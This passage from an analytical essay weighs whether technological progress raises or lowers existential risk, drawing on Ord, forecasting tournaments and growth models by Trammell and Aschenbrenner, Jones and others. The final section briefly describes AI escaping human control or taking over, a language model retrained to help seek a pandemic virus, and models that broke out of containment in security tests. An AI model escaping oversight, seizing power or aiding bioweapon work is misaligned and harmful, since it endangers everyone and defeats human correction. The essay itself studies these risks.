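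Clauset's 62 per cent is the chance that a peaceful stretch turns up somewhere in 181 years, but Pinker has reasons to expect a change at one particular time. If large wars came at random at their average rate for the whole period, 64 years would contain 8.5 of them on average, and five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. Chance remains a reasonable explanation, but a weaker one than the 62 per cent figure suggests. The 64 years are therefore slight evidence of a change, although Cirillo's section on war in the survey *Forecasting* (2020) says that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically".

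Clauset accepts that there may have been a real change, though not a dramatic one. He told Nautilus in *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* that a richer model, with information about who fought and where, might shorten the wait. A University of Oslo blog post used the same battle-death data and reached partly different conclusions. The studies that find a change date it differently. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists breaks around 1950 and 1965, with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other candidates. According to a review published by ISSF, Bear Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* finds no rise or fall since 1816 in how often states go to war, with exceptions such as western Europe.

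Even a proven decline would not show what the next great war would be like. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the conflict that killed the largest share of humanity, 19 per cent, took place in China in the third century. They point out that a war in ancient Italy could not affect anyone in Australia, whereas a modern war could affect everybody.

### A safe-looking record in a dangerous world

Suppose that ordinary hazards kill 50 of every 100,000 people a year, and that progress reduces this to 5. Suppose also that the same progress creates a 0.4 per cent chance each year of an event that kills 15 per cent of all people, which is Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. Such an event would kill 15,000 of every 100,000, so expected deaths per 100,000 are now

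5 + (0.004 × 15,000) = 65

a year, 30 per cent more than before. Yet the chance that a 75-year record contains no such event is 0.996 to the power of 75, or 74 per cent. In about three histories out of four, people who look back over a lifetime will see a tenfold improvement and nothing else.

As with rare black balls, a clean record is weak evidence here. Someone who began at even odds should still think the dangerous world 43 per cent likely after 75 quiet years. In that world, the chance of a clean record would fall below 5 per cent only after almost 750 years.

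A writer on progress can fairly object that the 0.4 per cent is invented, since the result depends entirely on it. If the yearly chance is below 0.3 per cent, this world has become safer on average, and at 0.1 per cent expected deaths are only 20. But a clean 75-year record would occur 86 per cent of the time with a yearly chance of 0.2 per cent and 74 per cent of the time with a chance of 0.4 per cent, so we can hardly use the record to tell a safer world from a more dangerous one. Economists have modelled how growth might change such a risk, but their models also need a starting figure.

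Anyone could use this reasoning to defend a belief in an invisible danger, so it can't be evidence that the danger is real. Evidence has to come from knowing how the harm would happen. For nuclear war, people know how many warheads exist, how long a president would have to decide whether to launch, and how often false alarms have occurred. Near misses like these false alarms let people learn from errors that they could not have survived if the errors had led to war.

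### Histories without survivors

Extinction raises a further difficulty, since only survivors can examine the past. In "Anthropic Shadow" (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this biases estimates of the worst risks. Let *P* be the chance that a certain catastrophe struck at some time in the past, and *Q* the chance that humans, or their ancestors, would have survived it. Among histories that still contain people, the share in which the catastrophe happened is

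*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it, half of all possible histories contain the catastrophe, but only one in eleven surviving historians would find any trace of it. Historians who estimated the risk from how often it had struck their own ancestors would greatly underestimate it, and the underestimate would be larger for deadlier events.

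The philosopher Teruji Thomas replied in "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" (2024) that there is no such bias, and that a clean record is evidence of safety. Survivors know not only what their records contain but also that they survived, which is more likely if catastrophes are rare. Suppose a hundred civilizations live on dangerous planets and a hundred on safe ones, and catastrophes destroy half of the first group and none of the second. That leaves 50 survivors on dangerous planets and 100 on safe ones, so a survivor should put the chance of living on a dangerous planet at one in three, down from one in two.

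Not everyone accepts that people may treat their own existence as evidence in this way. With enough planets, somebody would be alive to ask the question whether or not most planets were dangerous. Thomas's view is more natural for a single known history, though, and it usefully lets people treat the survival of their own species like any other observation. The dispute matters much less for Bostrom's threshold than for extinction, because an event that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave 85 per cent alive to record it.

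### The bound on natural extinction

Human survival becomes strong evidence over a long enough time. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used it in "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" (2019). If the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is μ, the chance of lasting 200,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*, is

(1 − μ)^200,000.

*Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" treats a higher rate as practically impossible. If the risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10 per cent, so the true rate is probably lower than that. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, which gives a tighter bound of 1 in 870,000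 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

Because survivors also made this calculation, the three checked it against evidence that does not depend on human survival. Mammal species typically last around a million years, and other early human species lasted for similar periods, which fits the bound. They also modelled how survivorship bias might affect the result and concluded that the effect was probably small.

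The bound covers only dangers that people have always faced, including natural ones that nobody has identified. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a yearly extinction risk of about 3 per cent, humanity would still have had roughly a 10 per cent chance of surviving until now. The method that puts natural risk below 1 in 8,700 a century therefore barely constrains estimates of the risk from nuclear weapons, and it constrains estimates for newer technologies even less.

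### Estimates by Ord and the forecasters

Where the historical record gives no evidence, people rely on judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with all natural risks together contributing about 1 in 10,000. His estimate for natural risk is close to the bound from the genus *Homo*. Nearly all the rest of the total comes from his judgement of unaligned AI, engineered pandemics and dangers that nobody has foreseen. The total allows for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks, and he has said that without them it would be nearer 1 in 3.

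Ord reassessed the main risks in a 2024 talk, "The Precipice Revisited". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen because the worst emissions paths had become less likely. He thought the risk from nuclear weapons had risen with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. For pandemics and AI, he saw changes in both directions. For instance, the new language models had learned a great deal about human values from human writing, but companies were racing to build them.

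The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from many more people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting political and economic events. They made forecasts, argued for them in teams and revised them, with prizes for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The two groups' estimates remained far apart. The table shows Ord's estimates for all existential catastrophes and the tournament's estimates for extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

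| Source of risk | Ord, next 100 years | Median superforecaster, by 2100 | Median specialist, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 6% |

The estimates are closest for nuclear war, where everyone can draw on eight decades of arsenals, crises and studies of its effects. For engineered pandemics, Ord's figure is about three hundred times the superforecasters'. Different definitions explain some of that gap, but they could hardly explain one so large.

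Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, where they got frequent feedback. Nobody has a record of predicting the end of the century, but some of the tournament's shorter questions have since resolved. The institute scored them in 2025 and found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall. Both groups had greatly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given an average chance of about 10 per cent to the scores that AI systems later reached on several tests, and specialists about 25 per cent. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold by that year at 2.3 per cent, and specialists at 8.6 per cent.

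Forecasters also tended to underestimate AI progress after ChatGPT's release. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most, but he had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it had scored 94 per cent by September.

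These scores measure how well people predicted the speed of AI progress, not how well they judged its danger. A forecaster who was wrong about the Olympiad could still be right that AI will not kill everyone. But expecting powerful AI to arrive late was a reason to think the risk before 2100 was low, and that reason is now weaker, so the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent deserves less weight than it did in 2022. The specialists' 3 per cent may be too high, because people who think a danger is negligible seldom make a career of studying it.

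## Does faster progress raise or lower total risk?

Ord and the tournament's forecasters estimated the risk of catastrophe at whatever speed they expected technology to advance, so their figures do not show whether a faster or slower century would be safer. That depends partly on whether the danger ever passes. In a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined creatures on many planets discovering the laws of nature and gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what they do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The time of perils is a supposed limited period of high risk, after which a more capable civilization becomes permanently safe. Parfit similarly thought that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries.

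If the danger does pass, people have a reason to hurry towards the safe period. But hurrying can be dangerous too.

### Risk per year and risk per invention

Some risks build up with time. Nuclear warheads on alert could start a catastrophe in any year, so the sooner a civilization learns to do without them, the fewer dangerous years it lives through. Other risks arise once, when people try something new. Any risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, for example, was limited to the morning it was tested. Haste can also add risk, for instance when rival laboratories skip tests to be first.

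Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 per cent a year, and that civilization needs 100 years at its present speed to reach safety. Doubling the speed halves the number of years, but the yearly chance may change as well:

| Speed and type of risk | Yearly chance | Years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 0.2% | 100 | 18% |
| Double speed, risk comes per year | 0.2% | 50 | 9.5% |
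| Double speed, risk comes per invention | 0.4% | 50 | 18% |
| Double speed, haste quadruples the yearly chance | 0.8% | 50 | 33% |

When risk comes from each invention, doubling the speed of progress means people make the same dangerous inventions in half the time, so the yearly risk doubles and the total stays the same. Many technologies carry both this one-time risk and a risk that recurs every year. A new method of altering viruses might cause an accident the first time anyone tries it, and then give terrorists another opportunity every year until someone develops a defence.

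### Why a richer society might buy more safety

The best-known economic argument for faster progress began as *Existential risk and growth* (2020), a working paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University. He proposed that people may now be living in a time of perils because they are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. He later rewrote the paper with the economist Philip Trammell and changed the model considerably.

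Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let *A* stand for the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share *x* of this, so consumption is *C* = *Ax*, and they give up the rest for the sake of safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky activities. The yearly hazard, δ, is

δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β,

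where δ̄, α and β are positive constants and β is larger than both α and 1. Substituting *x* = *C*/*A* gives the hazard in terms of consumption:

δ = δ̄ *C*^β / *A*^(β − α).

Better technology makes the world more dangerous if people go on consuming the same share of what they could, but safer if they hold their consumption fixed and put all the gains into safety. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubling technology doubles the hazard if the share stays the same. If consumption stays the same instead, the share halves. That alone would cut the hazard by a factor of four, so the hazard falls by half overall.

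Whether people would choose this depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1.5, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 2.8 times less to them. For any γ above 1, consumption alone can improve life only up to a ceiling. A rich society near that ceiling gains little from consuming more but would lose a great deal if a catastrophe ended it.

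Trammell and Aschenbrenner then imagine a planner who weighs consumption against safety for the whole of society. While society is poor, the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises as technology advances. Once society is rich enough, the planner gives up more and more consumption, and if γ is above 1 the hazard eventually falls at a yearly rate of

(β − α)(γ − 1)*g* / (β + γ − 1),

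where *g* is the growth rate of technology. They call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution first rises with income and then falls.

In their example, year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between the superpowers first became possible, and the hazard has now reached about 0.1 per cent a year. It keeps rising until about 2050, when safety spending begins. By the formula, with their values (α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and *g* = 2 per cent), the hazard eventually falls by 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Consumption by then grows at only 0.8 per cent a year, because the planner spends most of the gains from technology on safety. Civilization has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on. This time of perils lasts for centuries, and most of the risk comes after the hazard has started to fall.

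Rich societies do seem to buy more safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But people buy medicine and clean air largely for themselves and their neighbours, whereas a country that pays to prevent human extinction shares the benefit with the whole world.

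### What a ten-year leap would gain

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also calculate that if technology jumped forward ten years today, civilization would skip ten years of hazard and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off 1.1 per cent chance of catastrophe from the rush itself would cancel this small gain.

They find that stopping progress for ever would eventually be fatal. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, civilization would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000. They add that returning the world to 1924 would not help, even if the hazard was much lower then, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

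This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but few people who want to slow AI down are asking for that. At the same 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year pause would add about one percentage point of risk. If researchers used those ten years to cut a later one-off danger from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, the pause would lower total risk.

### When the Kuznets curve fails

According to the formula for the falling hazard, the argument can fail in two ways. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard does not fall fast enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain. People then keep valuing extra consumption enough that the planner goes on taking risks to get more of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think γ is above 1, as many studies of consumers suggest. The argument also fails if β is no larger than α, since safety spending then cannot keep up with the danger unless consumption falls towards zero.

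Third, the effect of faster progress depends on which technologies speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that all technologies advance together, but they also give a counterexample without that assumption. Suppose the hazard is *A* multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time *t* as 1/(1 + *t*)², regardless of *A*. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^*k* with *k* below 1, the total hazard over time is finite and civilization may survive. If faster progress raises *k* above 1, the total becomes infinite and survival is impossible.

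The safety factor could stand for courts, treaties or habits of caution, which take time to develop however fast research moves. Nielsen similarly worries that institutions move more slowly than technology. Progress that also sped up institutions would avoid this problem, but a breakthrough in AI or biology could easily come without any matching improvement in governments.

### The safest speed

The 2024 model can also include risk from making inventions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time it lasts. The three rows at double speed in the table above correspond to ζ = 0, 1 and 2. With no planner, faster progress therefore reduces total risk if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if ζ is 1, and increases it if ζ is above 1.

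This result changes if a planner is already spending on safety, because extra danger makes the planner spend more. Faster progress then reduces total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), a much easier condition to meet. But this assumes that one safety measure can cover several experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, while protective equipment must be bought for every laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress would probably not reduce risk in some other plausible models.

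In the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and could easily be high. According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate may be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

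A rate "above zero" could still be far below the present one. A rough calculation shows why. Let *s* be the speed of progress, with today's speed as 1. Suppose that existing technology creates a yearly hazard *a*, and that new experiments add a yearly hazard *bs*². A hundred years' worth of progress takes 100/*s* years, so the total hazard is

100(*a*/*s* + *bs*),

which is smallest when *s* = √(*a*/*b*). If *a* is 0.2 per cent and *b* is 0.05 per cent, the safest speed is twice today's. If the two numbers are the other way round, it is half of today's.

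So the case for speed depends on how much of the danger comes from things that already exist. Ord put the risk from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent over a hundred years, or roughly 0.001 per cent a year, which is a hundred times lower than the total hazard that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for today. Nearly all of Ord's 1 in 6 comes from mostly future dangers. Someone who accepts his estimates has little reason to speed up progress to escape present dangers, and should care much more about how carefully people develop the next few technologies. But once a method for making a deadly virus has spread, it poses a risk every year, and faster work on vaccines and detection would then help.

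Writers on progress have sometimes taken Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to prove more than it does. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to the risks, and ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. That is right if the danger comes from the time spent on each step. If each step has a fixed chance of going wrong, the pace makes no difference, and if researchers need time to learn from one step before they take the next, going faster is more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes society safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

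### How much risk growth can justify

Faster progress might be worth it even if it raises the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the growth that AI might bring. He begins with an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year it runs but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and studies of what people pay to avoid danger suggest that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times as much.

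Running the AI for one more year therefore gains 10 per cent of a year's consumption and loses, on average, 6 per cent (1 per cent of six years' consumption). The gain is larger, so society should run the AI. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to a year's consumption, and they should switch the AI off when it is worth ten times as much.

When that happens depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, the ratio rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have taken a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, by which time they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the AI has a 2 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, they should never switch it on, because the expected loss in the first year (12 per cent) is larger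 than the gain. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

In a second model, everyone faces the extinction risk once, when society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk that would be worth taking:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
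| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because extra consumption adds less and less to people's lives. Longer lives don't lose their value this way. Jones assumes a death rate of 1 per cent a year, so halving it would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. His planner would accept a risk of more than 1 in 4 to achieve that.

If γ is well above 1, rich societies buy a lot of safety, which supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hope that the time of perils will end. But people in those societies also gain little from getting richer faster, which weakens the case for taking risks to speed up growth. Someone who relies on the Kuznets curve to defend faster AI progress should therefore also accept Jones's low limits on how much risk to take, unless AI makes people live much longer.

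In Jones's model, placing more weight on future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI does nothing for health, but raises it if AI halves the death rate, since every later generation would live longer too. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent in the first case and rises from 30 to 91 per cent in the second. Part of this rise comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that when people live longer, the population grows faster permanently. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

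Many people would reject that conclusion, partly because, as Jones points out, they think extinction would be much worse than his planner assumes. The planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones also leaves out safety research, and notes that it may be best to delay using the AI until nobody can make it any safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would add that existing dangers continue during the delay.

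### Clancy's break-even point

Clancy asks whether a philanthropist should pay to make science work better if the result might also help terrorists make new viruses. Faster science would bring better health and higher incomes sooner, but it would also bring forward the start of what he calls the "time of perils", a period in which many more people can make such viruses. He estimates the size of each effect and compares them.

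Setting the dangers aside, Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If extinction is impossible, the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers as long as those dangers raise the yearly death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that would be 12 million extra deaths a year, about a fifth of all deaths today. The forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply a much smaller increase. Clancy finds that this conclusion holds under many assumptions about population growth, health and the timing of the dangers.

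Extinction makes the answer much less clear, because the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. If the specialists are right, then in one version of the model it would be wrong to speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's present welfare, and most longtermists think it is worth far more. If the superforecasters are right, faster science is good unless the future is worth an enormous amount.

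Clancy leans towards the superforecasters and thinks faster science is very probably good. The forecasts that have resolved so far don't clearly favor either group, so his conclusion is much stronger for pandemics that kill millions than for ones that could end civilization.

Clancy also considers whether people should speed up science to get through the dangerous period sooner, since later discoveries might protect against engineered viruses. This would be the Trammell and Aschenbrenner argument applied to biology. But his introduction contains a possible objection, which is that AI companies may develop defences against bioweapons on their own schedule, however well universities are run. Improving academic biology would then bring forward the weapons but not the defences, and add years of danger. Clancy leaves AI's own risks out of his calculation because companies now drive most progress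 in AI, and the reforms he studies would mainly affect academic research.

### Thorstad's doubt that the perils will end

Thorstad questions whether there is any safe period to hurry towards. People who think the present is very dangerous usually blame powerful technology. But future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the danger will grow.

He uses a simple model to show how much depends on this. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life. If the risk instead drops to 0.01 per cent a century after two centuries at 20 per cent, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth about 27 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, the cut is worth almost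 nothing beyond its effect on the present century.

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend but can expect a long life afterwards. That person should do almost anything to get through the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die, and may as well enjoy the time left.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its powers, but Thorstad finds them vague about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but he doubts that a Mars colony would be safe from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease. He considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments that the perils will end, but criticizes Aschenbrenner's 2020 version for treating consumption as the source of risk. The main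 risks from AI and biology come from technology itself, and safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that pushes asteroids away from the earth could also push them towards it.

The 2024 model addresses part of this criticism, because the hazard now rises directly with technology. But it assumes, rather than shows, that safety spending can always keep up, through the condition that β is larger than α. Nobody has measured either number for engineered viruses or advanced AI.

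Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that if Thorstad is right and the danger never ends, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed, so faster progress can't make it more likely. That is true, but faster progress could still make it happen sooner, and they acknowledge that civilization's life expectancy can fall when γ is below 1. For people alive today, a catastrophe in 50 years is much worse than one in 5,000 years.

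### Countries without a planner

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve and Jones's limits both depend on a planner who acts for society as a whole, and no such planner exists. Suppose a safety programme would cost $50 billion and be worth $500 billion to the world. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population would get about $25 billion of the benefit, so it would not pay for the programme alone. Every country would prefer the others to pay. Thorstad adds that elections every few years encourage politicians to neglect dangers that may not appear for decades.

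Economic growth doesn't solve this problem, and rivalry can make it worse. In a 2019 forum discussion of the first draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman argued that governments build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear can remain however rich their people become. Nuclear arsenals partly support his argument. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but the largest cuts came with the end of the Cold War, and the richest countries in history still keep thousands.

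Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefits of speed, but think the failure would have to be severe and long-lasting. Policy may well fail that badly, given how little the world spends on reducing existential risk. They cite Ord's estimate that spending specifically for this purpose was about $100 million in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. They consider this a great underestimate, since it leaves out both the profits companies gave up because of regulation and the spending that also prevents smaller disasters. But even a hundred times as much would be only about 0.01 per cent of world output.

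### When safety spending comes too late

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner apply this kind of analysis to AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. The term "p(doom)" refers to the probability that AI causes human extinction. They expect people would hand over more and more decisions to such systems, because companies that kept slower human managers would lose to competitors. If the systems' goals were compatible with human flourishing, people could become enormously rich. If not, everyone might die soon after the AI took control, or much later, when the systems gained a new ability or a risk that had built up unnoticed led to disaster.

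In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner can see the hazard each year and spend more on safety as society gets richer. Growiec and Prettner describe a world in which this would not work, because the same AI systems would produce both the wealth and the danger, and people could no longer correct those systems once they had taken control. A society that waited to get rich before paying for safety would act too late. Growiec and Prettner therefore think that people must solve the alignment problem at the first critical attempt.

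They conclude that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might choose not to build such an AI if the risk could not be eliminated. The planner would accept more risk only if extra consumption never lost its value, as in Jones's results for γ close to 1. Their forecast of an AI takeover is much more speculative than their point about timing, which holds for any technology that brings great wealth and an irreversible danger together.

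A far-sighted planner who expects to be rich later could avoid the trap by spending on safety now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner does something like this, because expecting a more valuable future makes it worth taking more care now. Growiec and Prettner find that real governments and companies are spending far too little on AI safety.

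## How each view treats advanced AI

How much a government should pay for AI safety depends partly on what it expects advanced AI to do. On the robustness view, AI is the most widely useful protective technology yet built. On the fragility view, AI could devastate civilization in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others or make them worse.

### A capability that helps with almost everything

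Crawford credits general capabilities, such as engines and strong materials, with much of the improvement in people's safety. AI is more general than any of these. The internal combustion engine helped farmers grow more wheat, while advanced AI might help grow wheat, forecast cyclones and design vaccines.

Medicine is probably the clearest case of AI's benefits. Nielsen, who is mostly on the fragility side, notes that artificial antibodies already treat cancer and arthritis, and that doctors use modified viruses to deliver gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. People designed these drugs without AI, but models that predict protein shapes are now good enough to help, and he expects AI to do much more of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could greatly extend healthy life, give everyone the material comforts of today's billionaires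 and help governments cooperate. Their paper is mainly a warning about the dangers, so the benefits are not really in dispute.

AI could also improve safety by finding flaws in software and in other AI systems. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for some safety work. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users quickly taught it to use racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks the embarrassment encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop training methods that suppress such behaviour. He compares this with aviation, where airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, largely because crashes are expensive for the industry. On the robustness view, companies will also pay to fix alignment for the same reason, since nobody wants to buy an assistant that ignores instructions.

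Delaying advanced AI would leave other dangers in place. About 60 million people die every year, so if AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. Natural extinction is a much weaker reason for haste, because Ord estimates its risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in 100,000 over a ten-year delay. The argument against delay is therefore mainly about ordinary deaths and dangers that people have already created, such as nuclear warheads.

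### Three claims about AI and fragility

Writers on the fragility side make three claims about AI. They often run them together, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two:

- AI hastens the discovery of dangerous inventions.
- AI may itself be the black ball, if it escapes human control.
- AI may give its owner so much power that the owner becomes a single point of failure for civilization.

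Nielsen worries most about faster discovery. He points out that humans, a slow-moving species, found every threat known so far, and that AI might find new ones, including recipes for ruin, ten or a hundred times faster. This could happen without the AI disobeying anyone. A deep understanding of viruses would help a doctor make a gene therapy and a terrorist make a weapon, because both need to control the same properties. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which Nielsen compares to preventing fires by making matches safe. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars it could retrain an openly available language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

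The claim about loss of control needs more steps. Companies would have to build systems that can outplan people, training would have to leave some of those systems with goals their makers did not intend, and people would have to notice too late to correct them. Nielsen regards such an AI as a recipe for ruin in its own right. There is some evidence that companies can't fully contain their current models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These were failures of containment, but none involved a system that people could no longer correct, which the claim requires.

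The claim about concentrated power applies even if the AI works as intended. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "human takeover", by whoever controls the most capable AI, as a separate danger from takeover by AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Nielsen recalls at least two occasions when one man, Stanislav Petrov or Vasili Arkhipov, chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange. If obedient machines did those jobs, nobody could refuse, and one person's error or cruelty could harm everyone. Several companies now compete to build the best models, which reduces this danger, but the competition may not last.

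Solving alignment would affect the three dangers differently. An AI that did exactly what its owner wanted would not escape control, but it would be more useful to a tyrant, and it would find dangerous inventions just as quickly for anyone allowed to use it. Nielsen argues that alignment research speeds up the discovery of dangers, because it makes AI more useful and so more widely adopted. He is probably right that it speeds up discovery, but it doesn't follow that the research is harmful, since companies might well release powerful models without it.

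### A century of invention in ten years

All three dangers would be harder to manage if they arrived quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that the total intellectual work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work people can do. One reason is that the models were improving quickly. In the years before 2025, companies increased the computing power used to train their leading models about 4.5-fold each year. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and improvements made after training were worth roughly another factor of three. Together these had about the same effect as increasing training computation more than thirtyfold each year. Companies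 were also acquiring more computing power to run the models.

Rapid growth in the research AI does makes little difference while AI's share of all research is small. But if AI does 1 per cent as much research as people do, and its contribution grows tenfold each year, it will match all human researchers after two years and do ten times as much after three.

To show what this might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

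Rapid technological progress would be hard to manage because people would not think, argue or learn any faster, and parliaments and courts would keep their usual timetables. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the last century at its normal speed while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that fast progress brings its own problems and that people should prepare for them now, but not that it is worse than slow progress.

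They also expect research to speed up unevenly, with the largest gains in fields that depend on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. This may favour attack over defence in biology, since people can do much of the work of designing a virus on a computer but have to test a vaccine on volunteers.

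Some delays come from rules that people could change. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give the public at least 15 days' notice. A writer on progress could reasonably propose fixing the rules and giving officials AI advisers as the solution. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend both, but they think some problems will arrive before those advisers are good enough, and that some agreements, such as those on sharing power, will be possible only before then.

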